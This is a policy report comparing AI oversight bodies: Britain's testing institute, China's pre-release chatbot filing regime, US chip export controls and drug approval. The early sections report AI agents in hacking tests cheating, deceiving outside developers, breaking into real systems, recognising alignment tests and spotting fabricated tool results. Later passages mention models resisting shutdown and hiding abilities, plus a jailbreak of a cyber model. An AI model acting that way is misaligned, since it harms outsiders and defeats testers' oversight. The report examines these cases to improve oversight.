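GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than it looks, because the model mostly held back when an attack seemed too difficult. The newer Claude models had low figures, but they were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test. A law giving the institute access to every model would not remove that uncertainty.

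#### The risks of testing

A body that tests for dangerous abilities has to handle models in their most dangerous form. The institute's decisions made the July incident more likely. It had accepted open internet access when models were weaker and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as they improved. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the challenge appear to have no legitimate solution, although agents misbehaved in other runs where they had everything they needed.

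The institute had some warning from its own research. In April it reported that an agent in a closed test environment had worked out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator. On 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action, it reported finding cheating in all its tests of hacking ability. Deceiving strangers is much more serious than cheating on a test, and the institute says it did not foresee anything so severe. Still, it probably knew as much about the behaviour of these models as any public body, and it did not use that knowledge to take precautions in time. A testing body needs the discipline to run a hazardous laboratory as well as expertise about models.

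Other testers have made similar mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) traces four break-ins, three that the company had disclosed in July and one it found later, to tests that a different partner had built. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth case.

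The UK institute has since stopped allowing internet access by default in its hacking tests, and staff must now justify it. It also announced monitoring that can block an agent during a run, and extra checks that each task has a legitimate solution. The institute's search for similar behaviour in past tests covers nearly four million messages, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

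One drawback of tighter containment is that a model may detect that it is cut off from the real internet. In the simulated scenarios, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 percent of runs that its tool results were fabricated. This makes it hard to know how it would behave on a real network.

### Should the institute have legal powers?

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argued for a statute in October 2024. Its paper *New rules?* (Smakman and Davies, 2024) compares AI with three areas that Britain already regulates by law: medicines, financial services and carbon emissions. Smakman and Davies conclude that AI needs independent institutions with adequate resources and statutory backing, and they include the testing institute among the bodies that should get statutory backing. They argue that experience in the other sectors suggests voluntary schemes can't replace a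 regulator with real enforcement powers. They also warn against giving regulators a second duty to promote innovation or growth, because it can compromise safety without much benefit to the public.

Because all three sectors already had statutory regimes, the comparison can't show how well a voluntary scheme with an expert tester would have worked there. The stronger argument for a statute is that the institute relies on voluntary access, which is least dependable for the models that most need testing, because a developer has most reason to refuse a test when it suspects the result will be bad.

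An argument against statutory powers is that much of what the institute gets depends on trust, and a law could secure access to a model without securing the developer's cooperation. The institute can disable developers' filters because it is, in its own words, a "trusted testing partner". For the July investigation, it could read the full reasoning of models from two competing companies. It and Anthropic also agreed that a few researchers on each side could study the uncensored transcripts, and they discussed their findings as they went. If the institute had been able to fine Anthropic for what it found, Anthropic's lawyers would probably have wanted a say in those discussions.

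That is a reasonable objection to combining testing with punishment, but a much weaker one to a right of access. As Stix suggests for AI agencies in general, a legislature can leave penalties to a different institution. Parliament could give the institute a right to test frontier models before release, require it to report refusals, and let another regulator penalise companies that break the rules. Companies would still be careful about what they told the institute, since its findings could reach the regulator. The EU's experience may in time show how much this matters, because the same office there questions developers and can fine them.

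The July incident has added a reason for a statute since Smakman and Davies wrote in 2024. A law could place duties on the tester too, such as meeting minimum containment standards and undergoing regular outside inspection. The institute disclosed the incident openly and asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to review it independently. But the institute chose the reviewer itself and was still negotiating the scope when it announced the review. People whose software projects are affected by a government experiment could fairly ask for an inspector that the government's testers did not choose.

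The Labour government said in 2024 that it would legislate to place binding requirements on the developers of the most powerful models. Rost found that Parliament had passed no such law by early 2026, and there was no sign of one by early December. The institute's legal position has therefore not changed since ministers created it. A shortage of expertise does not explain the delay well, since Britain already has the engineers that a mandatory testing law would need, at least for the few companies at the frontier.

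## China: registration and review before public release

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), can block the release of a chatbot, which Britain's testing institute cannot do. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first let officials question the chatbot, and cannot launch it until they are satisfied. The procedure is *beian* (备案), roughly "putting on record", which English-language writers usually call filing.

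### How a register became a review

The CAC started with the algorithms that choose which videos or articles people see. Under rules in force since March 2022, providers must file any such algorithm that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and carry out a security assessment (解, 任 and 周, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, 2026). Sheehan and Du (2022) called this register one of the world's earliest experiments in regulatory tools for AI. The register could not stop a launch, because companies had ten working days after launching to file.

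The CAC extended the duty to synthetic media in January 2023 and to generative AI that August. The August rules, the Interim Measures, largely repeat the older duties, but in practice the CAC added a second, much tougher procedure. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous analyst Bit Wise, reconstructs this procedure from official documents and from interviews in 2024 with Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through it. The lawyers sometimes contradicted each other and said that the process kept changing. One said that "practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later".

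A company with a new chatbot goes through roughly these steps:

1. It checks whether it has to file. The legal test is vague, but Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis*, find that in practice every public-facing AI service must file, including services developed abroad.
2. It files its algorithm online with the central CAC, together with a security self-assessment. Bit Wise's sources regarded this step as largely a formality. A filing agent's guide, AppInChina's *What is China’s AI Algorithm Filing?*, says that it takes up to 40 working days.
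3. It prepares a separate filing on the model for the provincial CAC office. This contains another self-assessment, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. According to the compliance vendor Tech Jack Solutions, the company needs at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, plus 500 prompts that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The last set catches a model that looks safe because it refuses everything.
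4. It gives the provincial office test accounts. Officials, or outside agencies working for the CAC, question the model. If they dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again.
5. Once the central CAC has accepted the filing, it issues a number and publishes the service's name. The company must then report any change to the filed information within ten working days.

An application that only calls a model already on the list needs just a lighter registration with the local office. A company that changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, will probably need the full filing, according to AppInChina's *What is China’s AIGC Filing?*.

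One lawyer told Bit Wise that it is not really possible to fail the model filing, since a company whose model falls short can always adjust it and try again. Some companies may repeat this process for a long time, so it is hard to give a typical waiting time. A company that launches without completing the filing risks a forced takedown, a fine and, in extreme cases, criminal charges against the people responsible. Some app stores also require a filing number before they list an app.

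### Is it a register or a licence?

Two scholars who work from the Chinese texts have disagreed about whether this process amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang cited lawyers' observations that many companies merely register their assessments with local CAC offices and need no licence. Matt Sheehan argued that officials ran the process more like a licensing regime, withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. Bit Wise quotes both and finds that regulators get access before launch and can block a service. That supports Sheehan on the model filing, but Zhang's description better fits the original algorithm filing and the registration of applications.

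The number of generative AI services filed with regulators has grown quickly. The figures for 2024 come from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, those for 2025 from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and the latest from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

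| Running total | Generative AI services filed | Applications registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The separate algorithm register is larger, with 5,822 entries by November 2025.

The CAC accepted about 20 model filings a month in 2024, 37 in 2025 and 50 in the first ten months of 2026. In 2024, one of Bit Wise's lawyers said that the CAC was struggling to keep up and was considering thorough reviews for high-risk models only. The increase since then could reflect more reviewers, companies learning what the CAC wants, or less careful review. The CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders cannot calculate how many companies it has held back. Pi and colleagues describe the required documents as sophisticated but are unsure that officials can verify them.

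### What the review controls

Everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected officials to mainly test the content of a model's answers. The Interim Measures require content consistent with "core socialist values", and since September 2025 providers have also had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds that Chinese rules cover model outputs more completely than those of any other regime it compares.

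Content suits this kind of control because it is easy to test. An official can ask a chatbot about a banned subject and see at once whether it answers, so the CAC can use what Coglianese and Lazer call a performance rule. The CAC had also supervised online platforms for years before chatbots existed.

Even so, review before launch doesn't catch everything. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign, the CAC acted against more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules and removed over six million items of illegal content, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree. The products outnumbered the services and applications on the CAC's lists by more than six to one. Some were probably trivial, and others may have filed properly and broken the rules later. The campaign also shows how much force the CAC can apply after a launch.

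The review deals much less with catastrophic risks. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after China's main AI conference, the authorities still focus more on information security and content than on catastrophic misuse or loss of control. Leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority.

The Interim Measures also leave out internal research and use, as *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes. A Chinese company whose unreleased model broke out of a test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, would have had no reason to file the model beforehand. The EU's AI Act has a similar gap.

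Models that people can download are even harder to regulate. The rules apply to services, so a developer that only publishes its weights arguably has nothing to file. Someone in China who builds a public chatbot on those weights does have to file, but a person running the model privately, or in another country, does not. The UK institute found that some Chinese open-weight models are only months behind closed ones at hacking. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Chinese developers defend open weights partly by arguing that security teams can inspect and adapt them for defence. That is a real benefit, but any user who wants to remove the refusals that officials tested before launch may be able to do so.

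### The institutions behind the filing system

The CAC relies on other bodies for much of its technical work. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, writes the standards that companies prepare to meet. CNCERT, the national computer emergency team, gives technical support. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, runs its own safety benchmark, and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory evaluates frontier models. Bit Wise could not identify the outside agencies that run the CAC's tests.

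The ratings below are judgements from public evidence, which is poorest on staff and budgets.

| Component | CAC | TC260 and the testing bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Strong on content, apparently weak on frontier risks | Growing, with real skill in a few laboratories |
| Resources | Enough to accept about 50 model filings a month, at unknown depth | Enough to write standards and run benchmarks |
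| Formal authority | Strong: it can block a launch or take down a service | Little of their own, though TC260's standards guide the CAC's review |
| Independence | Weak towards the Communist Party, stronger towards companies | Weak: TC260 drafts under CAC guidance, and most testers depend on the state |
| Durability | A lasting institution working under "interim" rules | Mixed, since several bodies and working groups date from 2025 or 2026 |
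| Links | Strong within the state and with app stores, weak with outside critics | Good with developers, weaker with security agencies |

The CAC lacks independence by design. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* notes that the CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department, which largely explains why the review concentrates on content. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a forum essay on how AI treaties might fail, argues that regulatory independence "isn't really an aspiration" in China's political system.

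### Frontier risks in standards and testing since 2025

China's official documents now describe frontier risks in some detail. The second version of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, issued in September 2025, covers loss of control and the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), issued a year later, describes models that resist being shut down, hide their abilities from testers or break into real outside systems to improve a test score. It warns that self-improving AI might outrun human control. It also acknowledges that people can strip the safeguards from open-source models and that developers cannot repair every copy. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that CAC research bodies, other institutes and companies worked on the text.

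But the framework is guidance, and the binding rules have changed less. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, reported that the revised Cybersecurity Law gained a clause on AI but no new legal requirements, and that a standard on AI emergencies mentioned frontier risks only briefly. A comprehensive AI law has been on the government's legislative plan since 2023. In July 2026 the state planning agency said it would speed up work on the law, but China had not passed one by the autumn.

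The binding duties the CAC has added concern how services treat their users. Rules on AI companions, which took effect in July 2026, require a security assessment when a service launches, when its technology changes substantially, and when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to a blog at the University of Cologne. Reviewing a service again as it grows or changes is a sensible precaution and could be useful for frontier models too.

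Testing has also expanded. CAICT added frontier risks to its benchmark, and TC260 set up a working group on AI safety (AI Safety in China). AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes another report on standards, this one covering agents, which the filing rules barely address. The report proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two, and mentions limits on how independently an agent may act. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led benchmark for less extreme problems, such as data leaks and false answers.

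China has no close equivalent of the UK institute. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared in February 2025, is a network of existing institutions. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that it mainly represented China in international discussions and did not seem designed to test frontier models at home. Some of its members do test them. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing frontier risks with Concordia AI, along with results from the laboratory's own evaluations. Companies have also made voluntary commitments, but AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that DeepSeek was missing from the second round of these, and that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the safety commitments it made at the 2024 Seoul summit.

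### Can coercive power replace expertise and independence?

Those who think China could strictly control frontier AI point to its filing system. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) argues that the existing requirements for assessment before release, monitoring and rapid response could extend to more severe threats. Precedent supports this, because the CAC has already extended one procedure from recommendation algorithms to chatbots and AI companions without waiting for a new statute. It could add a test for help with biological weapons to a review that companies already have to pass. Its warnings may also reach senior leaders quickly, since Cai Qi, one of Xi Jinping's closest aides, can see the CAC's work directly, according to Asia Society.

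Asia Society is nevertheless sceptical, citing an "expertise-authority gap". The Chinese bodies that know most about testing models often cannot make anyone act on the results, while those with authority lack specialists. No Chinese institution has a clear mandate to evaluate frontier risks, and responsibility for AI is spread across the CAC, the industry and planning ministries, the police, the security services and the army. The United States has a similar problem.

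Growth targets also discourage strict review. Framework 3.0 makes promoting AI innovation its "first priority", though it also gives development and security equal weight. Shenzhen has offered companies up to 1 million yuan for each algorithm they register. The Beijing Municipal Government advertises the city's more than 200 filed models, 30 percent of the national total, in *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity and Industrial* (2026). When a local government treats completed filings as an achievement, its officials have little reason to want a slower review. In 2024, Zhuang promised to streamline the process and cut companies' costs.

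The CAC can use its coercive power to get access to a model even when the developer would rather refuse, which British and American testers still have trouble doing. That power doesn't help its officials know what to look for when they test the model. The CAC could probably get that knowledge from outside experts, since it reportedly uses outside agencies already and the Shanghai AI Laboratory has experience with frontier evaluations. It has not visibly done so, which suggests that priorities matter at least as much as a shortage of experts.

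Independence is harder to obtain from others. A regulator under political direction can be very strict when its leaders want it to be, as China's leaders do about content. On frontier risks, they want both safety and rapid development, so an official who wanted to delay a leading Chinese model because of an uncertain danger would have to persuade superiors who also want that model to succeed. If the official failed, the public would probably not hear about it. Outside researchers can spot gaps in the American government's AI inventories, but the CAC publishes only short entries on the services it has accepted, in files that people have to download and compile themselves.

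## US chip export controls: controlling AI through hardware

The United States tries to limit AI development in China by deciding who may buy the advanced chips used to train and run large models. This is the job of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports of goods with both civilian and military uses.

Chip controls appeal to regulators with few staff because there are few companies to watch. Nvidia designs most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them. Chips also have to be physically shipped, whereas a thief can copy a stolen model to any number of computers. Because an exporter needs a licence before shipping, BIS can stop a sale without proving that the buyer has done anything wrong. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, rates physical goods as difficult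 to regulate, software as harder, and access to a model over the internet as perhaps harder still.

These advantages shrink once Nvidia has sold the chip. BIS then has to track it through resellers, server makers and data centres, many of them in countries where American agents have no police powers.

### From classification to prosecution

The first step is to decide whether a product falls under the controls. This requires engineers, because a chip maker can redesign a product to stay just below a limit. BIS handled 3,700 classification requests in 2023, according to *Export Controls* (2025), a Government Accountability Office audit of the bureau.

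Licence applications go to the departments of Defense, Energy and State as well as BIS, and each makes its own recommendation. BIS processed 37,943 applications for goods of every kind in 2023, 53 percent more than in 2013. The unit that handles them had 217 posts in 2013 and 218 in 2024.

The auditors also found that reviewers often lacked information the government already had. BIS writes reports on the risks posed by foreign buyers but keeps them on a classified site that few officials at other agencies can open. Energy Department officials don't always know that a report exists. Some reviewers have recommended refusing an application just to trigger the dispute procedure, which lets everyone see more of the evidence. Hiring more inspectors would not fix these gaps in how agencies share information.

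For some sales, officials visit the buyer before BIS issues a licence or after delivery to check that the company is genuine and has the goods. BIS made 1,509 of these end-use checks in 2023, about one for every 25 licence applications. Even a good check shows only where the servers were on the day of the visit.

Resales are harder to follow. *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) describes Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, drawing partly on New York Times reporting. In late 2023 the Commerce Department tightened its rules to block AI chip sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. Three weeks later, a newly formed Singapore company took ownership of Megaspeed, and within four days Nvidia had certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider. Megaspeed had no customers then and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash,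 but it later bought billions of dollars' worth of chips with outside financing. The sellers needed no licence because Megaspeed was, on paper, Singaporean.

Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. One possible supplier was Aivres, the American affiliate of a Chinese server maker that is under US export restrictions. American rules did not prohibit selling AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States.

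Requiring a licence before shipment is therefore useful only if the rules cover the right buyers. BIS would have needed staff who read ownership records and ask how a firm with almost no money can place such orders to catch a company like Megaspeed early. On 16 November 2026 the administration began requiring licences for AI chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The same rule bars China from renting large quantities of the chips it may not buy. Both changes close gaps, but they also give BIS more applications to review and require it to oversee rentals, which involve no shipment to inspect.

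The last step is punishment. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that its agents had helped obtain an indictment of three people over a multi-billion dollar scheme to divert servers through Southeast Asia (Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*). This appears to be the case reported in Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026), in which prosecutors accuse a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro of diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. The bureau's largest recent penalties concerned other goods:

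| Company | Penalty or settlement | What the case was about |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | $252 million | Chip-making equipment |
| Cadence Design Systems | $95 million | Chip design software |
| Bosch | $36 million | Micro-electronics and automotive software |

Total penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. This suggests more determined enforcement, though a single large settlement can change the total substantially. Fines also work much better against established companies with assets in the United States than against shell companies that can close quickly.

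### The bureau's money and staff

BIS is small for this job but growing. The figures below come from Kessler, GAO, Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025), Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) and the House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*. Two of the budget totals are calculated from the increases reported in these sources.

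| | Earlier level | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of the whole bureau | $191 million (fiscal 2025) | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement posts | 247 (fiscal 2024) | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officers abroad | 12 (June 2025) | 25 | 65 |

The two counts of officers abroad may not cover exactly the same jobs. Also, 52 of the bureau's 585 posts were vacant at the end of fiscal 2024, so the number of posts overstates the number of staff.

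The administration had asked for $303 million for 2026, but Congress granted only part of the increase. The House committee's bill for 2027 would grant the full $450 million requested, but BIS cannot spend it unless Congress passes a final version. The 2027 request also includes 38 specialised engineers to assess products and serve as technical witnesses in criminal cases, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*.

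Kessler said that enforcement resources were "spread too thin", that officials had more leads than they could handle, and that the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". The workload figures support the complaint, although an agency head asking for money has every reason to make it. The request would only slightly more than double the number of posts, a much smaller increase than the one Kessler called for.

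Nobody outside BIS can easily judge how many staff it needs. GAO found that the bureau had no long-term workforce plan. BIS had made one in 2016 but apparently stopped using it after a year, and by the time the auditors asked, the people who knew about it had left. The bureau's failure to keep a plan in use is as much a problem as its funding.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that new agents would pay for themselves through fines (Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026)). They might for a few years, but if they deterred violations, BIS would collect less in fines. Fine income is therefore a poor measure of whether the agents are worth their salaries.

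### How many chips get through

In 2025, researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide largely because they had to rely on indirect evidence such as press reports.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a group that lobbies for more BIS funding, wrote to Congress that Justice Department cases had revealed billions of dollars' worth of smuggled chips. If a chip and its share of the server cost $40,000, each billion dollars would represent 25,000 chips, so the cases are consistent with the think tank's range but hardly narrow it. The total also excludes schemes that investigators didn't find and includes charges that no court has yet upheld.

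Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, could have narrowed the range when he testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. He conceded that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time he had acknowledged that Nvidia's advanced chips were being smuggled to China.

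Senators repeatedly pressed Huang on how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, but he did not give a number. McGuire, who favours tighter controls, calls his answers evasive. Huang said that Nvidia had complied with the law and could not be held accountable for which companies its customers sold to. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he says he believes Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a buyer that it thought "was diverting or would divert" them to China. This leaves open whether Nvidia should have been more suspicious, and how many chips reached China through customers it trusted.

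The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether such companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, asked why the government had let the sales happen. Warren's question is more useful for judging institutions, because much of the vetting of buyers had in practice fallen to the seller, which earned money from each sale, and BIS had too few people to check the seller's judgement. Huang told the committee that Nvidia had since created a chief compliance officer and a board committee on export controls, but that no company alone could stop smuggling.

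McGuire wants investigators to examine the records of Nvidia and all its customers to find out how many chips went to which data centres. This count would also help verify an international limit on AI training.

### Location checks in place of inspectors

If chips' locations could be checked remotely, BIS might need fewer people to inspect them in person. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would make Commerce require a way to detect diverted chips. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists several permitted methods, including on-site audits, certificates from an American company that controls the chips, and automatic location checks using a trusted "landmark" server.

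The automatic check relies on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip answers, typically signing the reply with a secret key so that no other chip can answer for it. No signal travels faster than 300 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go there and back. If the reply takes t milliseconds, then:

distance ≤ 150 km × t

If a chip registered to a data centre in Singapore answers a Singapore server in 4 milliseconds, it must be within 600 kilometres of that server. That rules out China, since even the island of Hainan is almost 2,000 kilometres away. Passing the message through another computer would add delay and make the chip seem farther away. To evade this check, a smuggler would have to extract the chip's key or take the chip offline.

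A slow reply is much less informative than a fast one. If the answer takes 20 milliseconds, the chip could be in Hainan, or in Singapore on a congested network. A missing reply could be due to theft, a power cut or a customer who keeps the machines disconnected for security. The check clears many honest buyers with little effort and leaves officials with a shorter list of suspicious cases. They still need a register of where each chip belongs, investigators to follow up alerts, foreign governments willing to let those investigators in, and prosecutors. Most chips that smugglers have already moved would stay out of reach.

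The Congressional Budget Office expects in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill would require about $12 million of spending between 2026 and 2031. At $250,000 per employee per year, that would pay for about eight people throughout that period. They could write the rules and supervise the companies' systems, but not also visit data centres across Southeast Asia.

Nvidia's best-known objection is that hackers could exploit backdoors or kill switches built into chips, as its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025. Supporters of the bill can reply that a chip can report its location without having a kill switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, adds that the checks would protect privacy and let BIS focus its limited resources on smuggling, so that the government could approve more exports. These are good answers on kill switches,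 but any added firmware gives attackers something new to probe, and the design would need outside testing.

The industry has also questioned whether the technology works. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that Nvidia staff had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm the account. Still, Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had already deployed a technology called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, which makes it harder to argue that no such technology is feasible.

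One of the bill's weaker points is how much discretion it leaves to Commerce. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March would give Commerce up to a year to impose the requirement and would allow "periodic" inspections to satisfy it. Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that a buyer who knows when the inspectors are coming can move the evidence first. Location checks would be better than announced visits, but the bill allows either.

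The committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Negotiators then added it to the annual defence bill with two others. The AI Overwatch Act would keep Nvidia's Blackwell chips out of China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would tighten controls on chip-making equipment. The negotiated text appeared on 8 December, and both chambers still had to vote on it (Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026)).

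### Export law applied to AI models

The suspension that the Congressional Research Service described came in June 2026, when Commerce used its export powers on two AI models. On 12 June, Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which Commerce uses to notify an individual company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule requires. According to Egan's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce had used these letters fairly regularly for chip sales to China.

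The letter barred foreign nationals anywhere, including those employed by Anthropic, from accessing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the letter the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way round the safeguards meant to stop Fable 5 helping with cyberattacks. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method found only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had reportedly given the government the warning. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government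 had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it (Freifeld (2026), in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). If so, officials reversed their own assessment within days based on a company's report.

The legal basis was doubtful. Fable 5's users send questions over the internet and receive answers, while the model stays on the company's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rules treat "releasing" technology to a foreigner as an export, but that BIS had said in 2016 that potential access is not a release, and had classed cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Commerce could answer that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it enough questions. The essay argues that this is unconvincing because the rules exempt ordinary compiled software, even though engineers can sometimes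 reconstruct the source code from it.

The Commerce Department stretched an old power because it had no dedicated one. The Biden administration had put model weights on the export control list, but BIS rescinded that rule under Trump in May 2025. In the executive order of 2 June, ten days before the letter, the president had declined to authorise any mandatory licence for new models. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser 2026) argues that the government resorts to blunt tools because it has no trusted, standard process for evaluating frontier models and no proportionate remedies.

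Politics may also have influenced the decision. The administration had already blacklisted Anthropic after a dispute over military uses of its models, and it reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. The letter set no published standard that Anthropic had to meet, so outsiders could not easily tell whether the decision was meant to protect security or punish the company.

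Commerce restored selected partners' access to Mythos 5 in late June and lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, after reviewing the security concerns (Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). A legal technology company had sued a week earlier, arguing that using a model over the internet is not an export. Because the order has been lifted, the courts may never rule on that argument, and Commerce could send another such letter at any time.

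## Drug and aircraft approval: licensing and delegation in older regulators

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) each keep medicines or aircraft off the American market until the agency approves them, as an AI licensing agency would do with AI models. Both have published standards that took decades to write, whereas the Commerce Department had none when it restricted Anthropic's models.

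Companies do most of the testing in both drug and aircraft approval, since no government could run every drug trial and test flight itself. FDA employees decide whether a company's trials show that a drug works. The FAA, by contrast, delegates some of its decisions to Boeing's own employees, who judge whether parts of a Boeing design meet the safety rules.

### How the FDA got a standard of evidence

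A 1906 law let federal officials act against an adulterated or mislabelled medicine only once it was on sale. In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent and sold the mixture without testing its safety, killing about 100 people. From 1938 companies had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. But a company could go ahead if the agency did not object within a fixed period, normally 60 days, so drugs reached the market by default when the agency had too few reviewers.

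In 1960 a new FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. At the time, a drug was approved automatically if the FDA did not act within a time limit. Kelsey found the safety data thin and kept the limit from expiring by repeatedly asking for more. By late 1961 doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval and required companies to prove through well-controlled studies that a drug worked, in addition to proving that it was safe.

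The new standard required the agency to judge whether thousands of drugs it had cleared since 1938 worked. This was more than the agency could do alone, so it asked the National Academy of Sciences to assemble panels of outside experts. Regulations did not set out in detail what a well-controlled study was until 1970, 32 years after drug licensing began.

Staffing took even longer to catch up. The Congressional Research Service's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992* explains that approval had been slowing for two or three decades, partly because the science had become harder and partly because the FDA's resources had shrunk. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) reports that by 1992 a review took more than 29 months on average and 70 percent of new medicines reached patients in other countries first.

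### What the companies' fees paid for

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies for reviewing their applications. In return, the agency agreed to finish 90 percent of standard reviews within 12 months by 1997, a deadline later shortened to 10 months. The agency may collect the fees only if it spends at least as much public money on drug review as it did before, adjusted for inflation, so Congress cannot replace its own funding with the companies' money.

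GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2002) describes the first decade. "Priority" drugs are those expected to be a significant advance over existing treatments.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Staff reviewing drugs and biological products such as vaccines | 1,277 (1992) | 2,346 (2000) |
| Staff on all other FDA work | 7,736 (1992) | 6,571 (2000) |
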